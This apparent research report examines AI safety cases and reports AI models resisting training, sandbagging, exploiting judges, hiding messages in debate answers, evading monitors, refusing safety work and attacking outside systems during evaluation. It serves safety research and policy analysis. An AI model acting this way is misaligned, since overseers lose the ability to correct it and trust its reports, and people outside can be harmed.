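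Bob can pick a study at random. If Alice falsely claims that two-thirds of studies support her, at least a quarter of the studies she counts as support do not support her, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of choosing one of those. Over five levels, his chance of following a lie all the way down is at least one in 1,024, and about 3,000 debates would give him a 95 per cent chance of catching her. By comparison, checking every end point would take nearly 10 billion judgements if every level had 99 studies.

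This protocol handles the same problems as prover-estimator debate but has stronger guarantees. In the older protocol, Alice's answers are correct on average over many questions, and Bob may have to adapt his strategy to hers. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is the best strategy for each debater on every question, whatever the other does. This should make training easier, because neither model has to adapt as the other's strategy changes.

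They also prove that no protocol can use substantially fewer judgements on these problems if it treats human judgement as a black box, asking for verdicts but assuming nothing about how people reach them. Buhl and colleagues had hoped for a protocol that did not depend on stability, but such a protocol would have to make some assumption about how human judgement works.

The judge's time may be a smaller problem. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a circuit with *s* logic gates can compute the answer to a question, a judge needs to inspect at most log *s* + 3 bits of the debate. For a circuit with a million gates, that is about 23 bits.

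These proofs don't help if the human judges are wrong. Buhl and colleagues expected good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts of the case. Random mistakes should cancel out over many debates, but biases the judges share will not. A debater might also use a word in different senses in different branches of the argument, and a judge who sees only the end of one branch would not notice. Some true claims may be hard to defend, such as an experienced researcher's sense that an idea is promising.

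### Experiments with debate

A developer cannot predict from theory how real models will behave, and in 2025 the experimental evidence on debate was limited. Most studies had used short debates about a single set of reading-comprehension questions. Debate tended to help when the debaters could see information hidden from the judge, but not reliably otherwise.

The most encouraging later result is in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study. The researchers trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. When a second copy of the model criticised each solution, the judge remained reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with the critic, compared with 72.6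 per cent without one and 77.3 per cent when the researchers used the correct answers to set the rewards.

The benefit depended on limiting the length of the criticism. In early experiments without a limit, the critic wrote more and more and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long texts. Kenton and colleagues suspect that debate training will usually lead models to exploit the judge unless someone restricts what the models can do. This is a problem for the safety case because two models can be in equilibrium in a game that rewards the wrong thing.

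Their debates had at most a solution, a criticism and a rebuttal, so they did not test the repeated splitting of claims that the theory relies on. The evidence for extra rounds is mixed. Kenton and colleagues found that another round could make up for a weaker judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that rebuttals made no difference on coding and logic problems. In its tests, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

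In the sketch, an AI model imitates human judges because people could not judge every debate themselves. But *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that people corrected their judgements through debate and weaker AI models did not. A developer would therefore have to show that the judge model revises its judgements when a person would, as well as giving similar verdicts.

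### Exploration guarantees

A model can learn only from what it tries. If a debater never uses a certain good counterargument, training cannot reward it for doing so, and its progress may level off as if it had reached equilibrium. When a model deliberately avoids trying something to influence its own training, researchers call it exploration hacking.

The sketch therefore requires "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that the models are not giving up large rewards by leaving strategies untried. Buhl and colleagues admit that nobody knows how to obtain robust ones, and call this a major gap. They suggest keeping Alice unchanged and training Bob further against her. If her reward barely falls, she probably was not holding back. Other ideas are to train a separate model to predict what untried strategies would earn, or to have a trusted model produce many answers and see how good the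 best one is. They expect a solution will need new ways to examine the inside of a model.

They still prefer this problem to the broader one of proving that a model isn't scheming, because scheming is hard to define, whereas a developer can at least say what it means for a model to give up reward. This advantage disappears if the reward is wrong, because a model that explores more will then only find better ways to exploit it.

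In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could keep underperforming despite reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. They trained models to underperform on certain tasks, then used reinforcement learning to try to restore the lost performance. Some models resisted this training while still doing well on related tasks. Monitors that read the models' reasoning or watched their actions could detect the resistance, and training the models to imitate good examples quickly restored their abilities.

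The experiment shows that a model can resist training in this way, but not that one would do so without being taught, because the researchers trained the models to do it. Current frontier models sometimes reasoned about suppressing their exploration when they had enough information about their training. The remedy that worked is hard to apply to debate, because a company that wants answers beyond human ability may have no good examples for the model to imitate.

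### Honest answers and hidden aims

Even a model that always gives correct answers has some freedom in how it presents them. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) analyse this freedom mathematically for an older form of debate with cross-examination. The rules accept a debater's probability estimates if they are close enough to the truth, so the debater can consistently estimate a little high to convey one hidden message or a little low to convey another. Each estimate reveals very little, but the total information revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, and the verdict can still be correct.

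Holland and colleagues propose a further check for deviations that persist over many rounds, which reduces the debater's freedom but does not remove it. The research agent could similarly write a paper in which every sentence is true but the emphasis leads the company to a bad decision. Buhl and colleagues accept that their checks might miss such a paper. Their open problems include the step from honest answers to aligned behaviour, better protocols, more experiments, exploration guarantees and high-stakes settings.

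In a high-stakes setting, where one mistake could be disastrous, retraining the model afterwards comes too late. Buhl and colleagues suggest the model could propose many actions and debate them before taking any, though they are far from confident that this would be enough. A more modest use of their argument would be to apply it to an early, carefully confined system that helps researchers learn how to align stronger ones.

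### From safeguards to a risk estimate

Misuse raises a different problem, because the model may do exactly what a user asks. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) assumes an AI assistant that would be dangerous without safeguards, so its developer cannot make an inability argument. The paper, from Redwood Research, AISI and other organisations, shows how the developer could use tests of the safeguards to estimate risk. Its hypothetical attacker is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends at least two weeks on an attempt.

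The developer first pays a red team to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and records how long each member spends getting past the safeguards. The red team should be more skilled than the novices and have at least the same resources, and its members should not own shares in the company. Constant account bans would interrupt the main test, so the developer separately measures how long a ban delays an attacker and adds that time to the result.

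Clymer and colleagues next use what they call an uplift model to estimate how many attempts novices make each year, how long they are willing to continue, how their chance of success rises with time, and how much damage a success causes. The safeguards reduce risk by making every attempt take longer, so more people give up before succeeding. The assistant's "uplift" is the expected damage when novices have the assistant with safeguards minus the expected damage when they have no assistant.

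The figures in this example are invented. Novices make 100 attempts a year. An attempt that lasts long enough has a 10 per cent chance of success, and shorter attempts always fail. Each success causes £50 million of damage. The developer will accept an uplift of up to £12 million a year.

| Situation | Weeks needed | Attempts that last that long | Expected damage per year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
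| No assistant | 40 | 1 | £5 million | None |
| Assistant without safeguards | 10 | 20 | £100 million | £95 million |
| Safeguards add 20 weeks | 30 | 3 | £15 million | £10 million |
| Weakened safeguards add 10 weeks | 20 | 8 | £40 million | £35 million |

The developer may release the assistant with the full safeguards, because £10 million is below the limit. If the red team later finds a weakness that halves the extra time, the developer has to repair the safeguards or restrict access. Without the model, the developer would have only a number of weeks from the red team and would have to guess whether that was enough.

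The paper's formula for the risk with no assistant uses the success curve for the unguarded assistant, apparently by mistake. Taken literally, it would make the uplift negative for any safeguard that slowed attackers down, but the intended calculation is clear from the paper's definitions.

The result also depends on simplifications. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some are false, but they think a developer can make all of them conservative. One simplification is that the number of attempts is fixed. If the assistant's reputation attracted another 100 novices a year, expected damage with full safeguards would double to £30 million and the uplift would rise to £25 million, more than twice the limit, even though the safeguards would be just as strong.

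The safety case supports many of these inputs only with expert assessment. Clymer and colleagues call their model a "toy model" with very uncertain values, and advise caution when the conclusion depends on its details. If the developer always assumes the worst, the estimates may raise false alarms and burden companies needlessly.

### One month to react

Safeguards can weaken after release, when many more people look for ways around them. The developer therefore keeps the red team working for as long as the assistant is available, and lets it use any weakness that a novice could learn about or buy. When the estimates suggest that risk will pass the limit, the developer has one month to reduce it.

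Clymer and colleagues chose one month arbitrarily, as a placeholder for the time a real developer would need to respond. They tested it in a simulation in which the safeguards suddenly fail completely. With their example values, risk took three months to pass the limit, because novices still needed time to finish their attempts. A developer who needed one month to respond would therefore have about two months to notice the failure. But they assumed that news of the failure would not lead more people to attempt misuse.

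The argument does not work for harm that happens quickly. Clymer and colleagues say a month would be too long if a user could cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such threats to future work. Cyberattacks may already be such a threat, given how quickly GPT-6.2 Astra got through AISI's hardest simulated network.

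## Which open problems has the institute listed, and how far have they been solved?

AISI listed open problems in three publications between August 2024 and February 2025, and few of the problems have a solution that a developer could use directly in a safety case. Researchers have learned most about testing what models can do, partly because newer models exposed the weaknesses of the old tests. They have also worked out how hard it is to quantify confidence in a whole safety case. Nobody has settled how to word the top-level claim or how to show that an argument is complete.

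### What the lists have in common

AISI named three obstacles in its founding post: every safety method for very capable models depended on unanswered scientific questions, a safety case needs failed attacks as well as positive evidence, and researchers disagree widely. The post gave five examples of this disagreement. Goemans and colleagues ended the cyber template with five research questions. Buhl and colleagues summarised the main problems from the February 2025 paper on AISI's blog and referred readers to the paper for a more detailed list.

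| Problem | Founding post, August 2024 | Cyber template, November 2024 | Blog summary, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will models undermine safety measures or tests? | Yes | Only as a doubt within the argument | Yes |
| How much structure, and which notation? | Yes | No | Yes |
| How confident is the developer in each claim? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Do tests and arguments carry over to other conditions? | No | Yes, for tests with human volunteers | Yes |
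| Do testers draw out a model's full ability? | No | Only as a doubt within the argument | Yes |
| How should developers deal with defeaters? | In part | Yes | No |
| How should they count more frequent attacks, and attacks by AI alone? | No | Yes | No |
| How can they show that nothing is missing? | No | Yes | No |
| How should they word the top-level claim? | No | No | Yes |
| Can people supervise much stronger models? | Yes | No | No |
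| Is mathematical proof practical? | Yes | No | No |
| Will AI stop improving before it is dangerous? | Yes | No | No |

The founding post is mostly about what future AI will be like. By February 2025 AISI was asking what a developer should write down and measure, probably because its staff had tried to write a complete argument. Researchers quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?* saw similar gaps. They said the main obstacles to comprehensive safety cases were a lack of agreement on methodology, insufficient basic science and unsolved technical safety problems.

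These problems need different kinds of work. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a literature review, distinguishes three kinds of problem: those where scientists lack agreement, those where AI fits badly with established risk management, and those where everyone agrees on what to do but companies do it poorly. Sandbagging is a scientific problem, so more experiments should help. Confidence is partly a problem of fit with established risk management. In the car and aircraft industries, standards specify how much rigour each level of risk requires, but Barrett and colleagues point out that frontier AI has no such standard, so developers have to decide for themselves when they have done enough.

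### The disagreements of 2024, two years on

AISI defended starting work on safety cases in 2024 against the argument that AI might stop improving before it could do severe harm. It replied that nobody could be sure, so it made sense to prepare for both outcomes. Models have since solved the hardest simulated network AISI had built, so there is little reason to wait, at least for cyberattacks.

AISI also asked whether sufficiently capable models would try to subvert the measures meant to contain them. The evidence so far depends heavily on the model and the test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They confirmed no case of sabotage, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to engage with the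 safety work. Open refusal is much less dangerous than secret sabotage. In OpenAI's later tests with very hard tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the surrounding security systems more than half the time. Developers can therefore no longer dismiss subversion as speculation, though they can't assume that every model will attempt it.

Researchers also disagreed about whether developers could use mathematical proof on frontier models. AISI has settled on a compromise that it calls an "asymptotic guarantee", a proof that some claim about the model is true if training has converged. Experiments then have to show that it has. The theorem about debate is a proof of this kind, but nobody has come close to showing that real research questions meet its strict conditions. It is equally unclear whether people can supervise much stronger models, because the debate experiments had mixed results.

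### How sure can anyone be of a whole safety case?

The cyber template states its claims as true or false, which makes it hard to see how quickly small doubts add up. Suppose a safety case needs ten independent claims to be true and the developer is 95 per cent sure of each. The chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of the whole, the developer would have to be about 99.5 per cent sure of every claim.

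The figure of 60 per cent is correct only if the ten claims are independent. If they all rest on the same test, so that they are true or false together, the chance that all ten are true could be as high as 95 per cent. If each would fail in different circumstances, it could be as low as 50 per cent, because ten doubts of 5 per cent add up to 50. Barrett and colleagues use this "sum of doubts" calculation as a cautious lower limit. They list independence among its assumptions, but the limit holds however the claims are related, so it is useful to a reviewer who doesn't trust the developer's account of how they depend on each other.

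Adding up the doubts in an argument can also be uninformative. Barrett and colleagues tried both calculations on their seven-part argument about reacting to a novel cyberattack within a week, using invented confidence levels between 60 and 90 per cent. Multiplying the levels gave about 17 per cent. Subtracting the total doubt from 100 per cent gave a figure below zero, from which a decision-maker can conclude only that the argument is nowhere near good enough.

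Comparing versions of an argument may be more useful than the total. In the same example, removing a doubt about how quickly monitors notice an attack raised the total from 17 to 25 per cent, while removing a doubt about whether the company would take the system offline raised it only to 20 per cent. If removing either doubt took the same effort, the developer should improve the monitoring first. This advice might still be right even if all the numbers were somewhat wrong.

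Barrett and colleagues see two possible ways to reach higher confidence. One is to support a claim with several different arguments, any of which would be enough. If two arguments each have an 80 per cent chance of being sound and their failures are independent, there is a 96 per cent chance that at least one is sound. But two arguments about the same model often use the same tests, so their failures may not be independent. The other is to make a weaker claim. A developer could be more confident in claiming that harm above a certain size has no more than a stated probability than in claiming that there is no risk.

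A claim like this involves both the chance of harm that the developer states and the chance that its argument is sound. Doubt about the argument can add far more risk than the developer claims. Suppose a developer claims that the chance of catastrophe is one in ten million per year and is 95 per cent sure of its argument. If the argument is wrong, the chance might be one in 1,000. The 5 per cent of doubt then contributes about one in 20,000 to the risk, 500 times the claimed figure. Stating the claimed chance more precisely would not help, so a decision-maker should ask about the argument first.

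Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed the Assurance 2.0 method used here, advise developers to use such probabilities mainly for less critical systems. Barrett and colleagues accept that credible numbers are very difficult to obtain, but still recommend assessing confidence because the process makes people look for doubts. They ask for common guidelines for doing it. AISI's question about how to quantify confidence therefore has a partial answer, since the arithmetic is easy but its inputs still come mostly from judgement.

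### Top-level claims and notation

AISI has moved least towards a single answer on how to word a safety case's claim about risk. Its template claims that a system poses no "unacceptable" cyber risk, which is easy to agree with but hard to test. The later misuse example compares expected damage with a limit that the developer sets. This can be tested, but somebody has to defend the limit and the estimates behind it. A board that received both kinds of claim would struggle to compare them.

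The choice of notation is also open. Goemans and colleagues preferred Claims Arguments Evidence to Goal Structuring Notation because newcomers find it simpler. That is a sensible reason, but it doesn't show whether reviewers find more mistakes in one notation than the other. A fairly simple experiment could settle that by giving two groups of reviewers the same flawed argument in different notations and counting the flaws each group finds.

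In 2024, AISI suspected that notation would matter less than people hoped. It expected most of the crucial details to depend on scientific debate about experiments, whatever structure a safety case used.

### Doubts nobody has thought of

Goemans and colleagues wanted a systematic way to deal with defeaters and to decide which matter most. Assurance 2.0 supplies a strict rule that a claim affected by a defeater counts as unsupported, along with every claim above it, until someone has either refuted the defeater or assessed and accepted the remaining doubt. By this rule, the cyber template can't yet support its conclusion, because its eight defeaters are still open. That isn't a flaw in a template, but a developer who filled it in and ignored the defeaters would have the same problem.

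Barrett and colleagues add that developers should start with defeaters that are likely to prove correct, easy to investigate or close to the top of the argument. If a defeater near the top proves correct, the developer may have to redesign the whole argument, wasting any time already spent on details lower down. These criteria can conflict, since a serious defeater near the top may be the hardest to investigate.

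Barrett and colleagues also wrote a checklist for finding defeaters. Some entries concern logic, such as a test whose designers assumed the inability it was supposed to prove, or the word "uplift" changing its meaning between one level of the argument and the next. Others concern human habits. For example, a team might notice that it had picked an unusually hard exercise, which made its model look weak, and replace it with an easier one. They recommend using critics from outside the company whose explicit job is to find flaws.

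A checklist makes a developer less likely to miss a known kind of mistake, but it cannot prove that a list of dangers is complete. One entry is whether the developer has acknowledged that some risks are unpredictable. Barrett and colleagues tentatively propose a new category, "contextual doubt", for outside changes the developer does not control. This category lets a safety case include the problem but does not solve it.

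In their October 2024 paper, Buhl and colleagues addressed the same difficulty differently, by asking for research on when and how to update a safety case after a model's release. This approach seems more promising, because a developer who can't foresee every danger can still decide in advance which events will require a review of the safety case. The misuse example does this for one kind of event, a weakening of the safeguards.

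Two gaps identified in the template have begun to close. Later risk models include more frequent attacks, and by May 2025 AISI had begun measuring one danger from AI systems acting alone. That month it described a benchmark of 50 tasks that a model would need to master to copy itself across the internet.

### Can a test be trusted?

AISI's questions about elicitation and sandbagging both concern whether a low score means low ability. *Our Research Agenda*, which AISI published in May 2025, describes its efforts to improve elicitation. One team built agent software around models and experimented with prompts, tools and further training. AISI reported that its agent had the best known result on Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises. AISI also used "expert probing", in which it put cyber and AI specialists in a room with a model to find out how far the model could get and how little human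 help it needed.

These efforts gave better estimates, but they could not establish the limit of a model's ability, as AISI's 2026 work on token budgets showed.

The agenda describes three ways a model might hide dangerous behaviour, and uses the word "sandbagging" for all of them:

- The model misbehaves so rarely that a limited number of tests is unlikely to catch it.
- The model misbehaves only when it has evidence that the date is later than any test before release.
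- The model notices that it is being tested and underperforms on purpose.

Rare misbehaviour is hard to catch by testing. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 runs, a test of 100 runs has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. Testers would need about 3,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of catching it at least once. Yet a popular product could quickly reach a million runs, which would mean about 1,000 incidents. More testing solves this for tasks that are quick to run, but it is much less practical for a simulated network on which a single run takes hours.

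AISI was investigating two groups of detection methods. The first uses only what the model writes, for instance by monitoring its reasoning for signs that it knows it is being tested. The second uses "linear probes", simple detectors trained on the model's internal activity. AISI planned to compare the two groups because each may work where the other fails. A model's reasoning is easy to read when it is in plain English, but AISI also wanted to be ready for models whose reasoning is hidden or unreadable.

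To use such a detector in a safety case, a developer would have to show how often it misses a sandbagging model. This is difficult because researchers need examples of sandbagging to test it on, and they usually have to create them by training a model to underperform. A detector that catches those models might miss one that learned to hide its abilities in some other way. The 2026 experiments by Jang, Falck and colleagues have the same limitation, but they offer some support for the template's main remedy, fine-tuning on good examples.

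It is also still uncertain how far test results carry over to the real world. In its agenda, AISI planned to build more realistic simulated networks and to run studies comparing what unskilled people can do with an AI model to what they can do with only the internet. It has since built harder networks, but its tests on them don't include the human attacker the template is about.

### How sketches set research priorities

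AISI uses safety case sketches to plan its research. Its researchers write down the claims that would have to be true for a safety method to work, look for those with too little evidence, and turn these into research problems. The agenda says this "enables us to prioritise our empirical work". Researchers can postpone work on claims that already have strong support, and experiments whose results would not affect the argument.

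The sketch on AI control, for example, argues that a company could safely use a hypothetical AI agent internally because the agent could not leak sensitive data. This argument depends on three claims: that the red team has drawn out the agent's full ability to steal data, that the control measures work at least as well in real use as they did in the test, and that the developer has used the results to make a cautious estimate of the chance of a leak.

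Each claim suggests some research. Control measures have to work as well in real use as in tests, so the test environment should resemble a real AI company. AISI therefore built and released ControlArena, a set of test environments that imitate developers' code and infrastructure. The claim about the red team requires stronger simulated attackers, so AISI planned to alter the attacking model's weights rather than rely only on instructions. It also wanted studies of human code reviewers, because earlier research had often used language models in their place.

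In his talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the debate sketch, went through the same process for debate. He hoped that the same smaller problems would still matter if researchers replaced debate with another method of supervision. If he is right, research on those problems will keep its value even if debate fails. Otherwise, a detailed sketch could lead people to spend years on problems specific to a method that didn't work.

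### Eliciting bad contexts

One of the smaller problems, posed by Irving, Bloom and Korbak (2025) in *Eliciting bad contexts*, is whether researchers could start from a situation in which a model behaves harmlessly and find a related one in which it would misbehave. For example, a coding agent might write clean software in every test but add a backdoor if it saw that the code was for a bank's payment system. Put simply, researchers want to find a piece of text that produces a bad result when given to the model.

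Finding the text is hard because the model may be behaving well so that it can misbehave later. Checking a candidate text is easier: the researcher runs the model on it and looks at the output. Irving and colleagues therefore think this problem could be easier than the broader one of getting a model to reveal everything it knows.

AISI suggests that solving the problem of finding bad contexts would fill a gap in a safety case for methods like debate. The search could uncover winning counterarguments that a debater had not tried. It could also help with control, where one AI model monitors another. An attacking model might include a secret signal that makes the monitor ignore the attack, and researchers would want to find that signal before the attacker used it.

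Treating this as a separate problem also lets people work in parallel. Specialists in interpretability can look for bad contexts without having to explain the whole model, and specialists in debate can continue on the assumption that someone will work out how to find those contexts. That assumption is risky, because no approach had worked as of January 2025, as Irving and colleagues acknowledged.

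One reader objected that the goal was unclear. With enough effort, an attacker can make almost any language model produce almost any short text, so every model has some bad context. Finding only jailbreaks would reveal little about whether the model had harmful aims of its own. Irving and colleagues had raised this difficulty in their post. They still thought it made sense to look for bad contexts that aren't jailbreaks, but conceded that these were harder to define.

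The post did lead to further work. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark for methods that alter a prompt to trigger a chosen behaviour or pattern of activity inside a model. Joseph Bloom, who co-wrote the post, also worked on the paper. The benchmark scores the altered text on fluency as well as effect. Fluency matters because gibberish that breaks a model is little evidence of how the model behaves with ordinary users. The researchers also improved an existing search method by adding help from a language model and a tool that fills in missing parts of a text, and reported that it balanced effect and fluency well.

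Researchers can now compare methods on a common test, which they could not do when Irving and colleagues wrote. But in a safety case, a developer whose search finds no bad context must also argue that the search would have found one if it existed. In its founding post, AISI set the same requirement for every failed attack.

### The Alignment Project

AISI also funds other researchers to work on open problems. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on alignment and control, with more than £15 million. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first 60 grants in February 2026 and reported that total funding had reached £27 million. This includes £5.6 million from OpenAI, and the other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes. The fund received more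 than 800 applications from 42 countries and accepted roughly one in thirteen.

AISI's *Our priority research areas* gives the fund two aims, which match two kinds of safety argument. The first is to find ways to prevent AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try, and a control argument has to show that such prevention works. The second is to find ways to design systems that don't try, and a trustworthiness argument has to show that a system doesn't. In its May 2025 agenda, AISI had listed grants as one way to get outside researchers to work on its problems.

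Below that level, the connection with safety cases is looser. AISI does not mention safety cases in its announcement of the grants or its overview of the research areas. It arranges the topics by academic discipline, roughly from theory to experiment, rather than by the claim they support, as a sketch would. It also welcomes projects on problems it has not described and refers applicants to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research for ideas.

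Some topics clearly overlap with gaps in the sketches. AISI's topic page *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* includes protocols for controlling models that may be deceptive, which the control sketch needs. It also includes reward models that are harder to exploit, which would benefit debate, since models in the debate experiments learned to exploit the judge. But many alignment researchers were interested in both topics anyway, so the overlap is weak evidence that the sketches led AISI to choose them.

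The three projects that AISI chose as illustrations vary in how close they are to its sketches:

| Project | What the researchers will do | Connection with the sketches |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI, at LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio | Build a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them | Resembles debate, but has its own design |
| Mechanism and information design, led by economists at Yale and MIT | Study how rules, incentives and memory affect what AI systems do | Indirect |
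| Precision optimisation, at Stanford | Make it easier to predict which solution training will reach | Could help to show that training has converged, though the sketch needs this for two competing models |

AISI selected proposals based on their relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness and team. A project could score well on all of these without supplying evidence for any claim in a sketch. The sketches probably influenced the topics that AISI's own staff knew best, but the portfolio looks like a broad investment in alignment research. That may be wise, since the sketches cover only a few possible safety methods.

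When AISI announced the grants, it expected to open another round in summer 2026. It later wrote on *The Alignment Project* website that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, but that it expected to offer other academic grants.

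## How have developers worked with the institute, and what have they promised?

Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have each promised some form of written argument that their most capable models are safe. These promises are in the companies' own policies, which they can rewrite. The promises apply to different decisions. Google DeepMind requires a safety case for some releases, while OpenAI's most detailed guidelines concern training.

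When AISI announced the programme in August 2024, it had already begun research on sketches with two frontier AI labs, which it didn't name. It hoped to publish sketches that anyone could inspect. If a collaboration was too sensitive for that, AISI would help people with different expertise examine the work, then publish the parts and lessons it could separate from the rest. These terms make it more comfortable for a company to show AISI a weak argument, but readers of the published lessons may not learn which company's argument they came from or what AISI left out.

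Developers have also given AISI access to models before release and helped fund the Alignment Project. Neither the access nor the funding commits a company to writing a safety case, and a company would have to change its own rules to make that commitment.

### Google DeepMind: safety cases before release

Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, according to its *Frontier safety* page. Three months later, AISI welcomed the framework's second level of deployment safeguards, a "safety case with red team validation".

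The second version, from 4 February 2025, extended the requirement to every "critical capability level", the company's term for an ability that could lead to severe harm without safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) said it would develop the safeguards and the safety case, then submit the case to "the appropriate corporate governance body", which would have to approve it before the model's general release. After release, the company would keep both up to date.

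This is a fairly strong promise, because a rejected safety case stops a general release. But it leaves the decisive review to a corporate body, whereas the 2024 wording called for validation by a red team. Senior managers can decide whether to accept a risk, but they may lack the time and skill to check a long technical argument for flaws. In AISI's review loop, a red team checks the argument first.

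Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced the third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025, with more kinds of risk and a revised method of assessing them. The current version, 3.1, followed in April 2026. *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls the safety case "supplemental" and uses it to inform an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards. It also introduces "tracked" capability levels, which are lower than the critical ones. The company assesses the remaining risk when a model reaches a tracked level, but promises a safety case only at a critical level.

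| What the model has reached | Is a safety case required? | When must the risk after deployment safeguards be acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| No listed level | No | The company already considers the risk acceptable |
| Tracked level for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear misuse | No | Before external deployment |
| Critical level for misuse | Yes | Before external deployment |
| Tracked level for AI research and misalignment | No | Before external or high-risk internal deployment |
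| Critical level for AI research | Yes | Before external or high-risk internal deployment |

If a new model reaches the critical level for cyberattacks, Google DeepMind needs a safety case showing that deployment safeguards have made the risk acceptable before it offers the model to outsiders. Without that safety case, it may still continue to train the model and let its own staff use it, as long as it protects the model's weights well enough. This order makes sense if the only danger is a malicious customer, but less sense if the model might attack someone before release, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Google DeepMind's rules for AI research and misalignment cover high-risk internal use, but they don't require acceptable deployment safeguards for further development either.

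The company also decides when a model has changed enough to need another full capability assessment. It repeats the assessment only if a later version is meaningfully more capable and the company believes the change could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. To find out, it checks various checkpoints after further training. This could catch a change like the one AISI found in Claude Mythos Preview, whose newer checkpoint finished a simulated industrial attack that the earlier one had never finished. The company may also skip the assessment for low-risk external deployments, such as access for a few trusted testers, if its governance staff accept the remaining risk.

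*All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of company policies, quotes Google DeepMind's list of bodies that may approve its response when a model nears a critical level. The list includes two internal bodies, the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the tracked levels and stricter security but called the new governance section "thin". It criticised the framework for still relying on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

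Google DeepMind sets no numerical threshold for acceptable risk, so much depends on its internal judgement. It considers how well the safeguards work and how widely it will deploy the model, and wants safeguards to be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation". A reviewer could therefore agree with every technical claim in a safety case and still be unable to tell whether the company should release the model.

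### Anthropic: from affirmative cases to Risk Reports

In 2024, AISI noted that Anthropic had included "affirmative cases", its early term for safety cases, in its sketch of the rules for ASL-4, a future level in its scale of AI safety precautions. Under that sketch, Anthropic would make such a case once a model was capable enough to need those precautions.

By 2025 Anthropic's promise was more specific. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, the safety case would have to identify "the most immediate and relevant risks from models pursuing misaligned goals" and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. High-risk cases would go to the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors.

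An affirmative case resembles a safety case because the company has to give positive reasons to think a model is safe, not just report that nobody has found a problem. But this one would cover only misaligned goals, so a model that faithfully helped a criminal would need a separate argument. The phrase "most immediate and relevant" also sets a lower standard than completeness, since a developer could deal thoroughly with three obvious dangers and leave out a fourth, less likely one.

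Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It relies on Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and drops the earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The loss of the pledge to stop matters more than the change of name, because a Risk Report could contain as good an argument as an affirmative case. Under the old policy, a company had promised to stop if it could not show that its safeguards were adequate, whereas the new one allowed it to publish that conclusion and continue if a rival was close behind.

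### OpenAI: from capability thresholds to training runs

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI promised that before deploying a model with High capability, it would have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For a model with Critical capability, it promised such safeguards during development as well. The company's Safety Advisory Group evaluated models and reported to OpenAI's leaders and a board committee.

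These thresholds applied to three tracked categories: biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI placed sandbagging, autonomous replication and undermining safeguards in a separate group of "research categories" because they did not yet meet its criteria for tracking, which included being plausible, measurable and severe. So a model's tendency to undermine its safeguards did not trigger the same requirements as its ability to help a hacker.

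In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices matched new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks, including practices that went beyond what the law required.

The Hugging Face attack that July showed the limits of rules that depend mainly on capability and deployment, because the agents did their damage while OpenAI was evaluating them. In September, another model briefly got internet access through a misconfiguration, and OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models.

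On 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that "structured safety documentation should be required" before anyone continued a frontier reinforcement learning run. It said these documents would "ideally" be safety cases, but called safety cases an "aspirational north star", so it did not make a full safety case a condition of training. Unlike the 2025 thresholds, the proposed requirement would apply to every frontier reinforcement learning run, whether or not the model had passed a test for dangerous abilities.

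The guidelines covered only this stage of training, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* pointed out. They did not apply to use inside the company or to public release. Google DeepMind's safety cases cover those two decisions, but not this stage of training.

### What OpenAI's documents should contain

OpenAI wants the argument to cover alignment, containment and monitoring, so that each can limit the damage if another fails.

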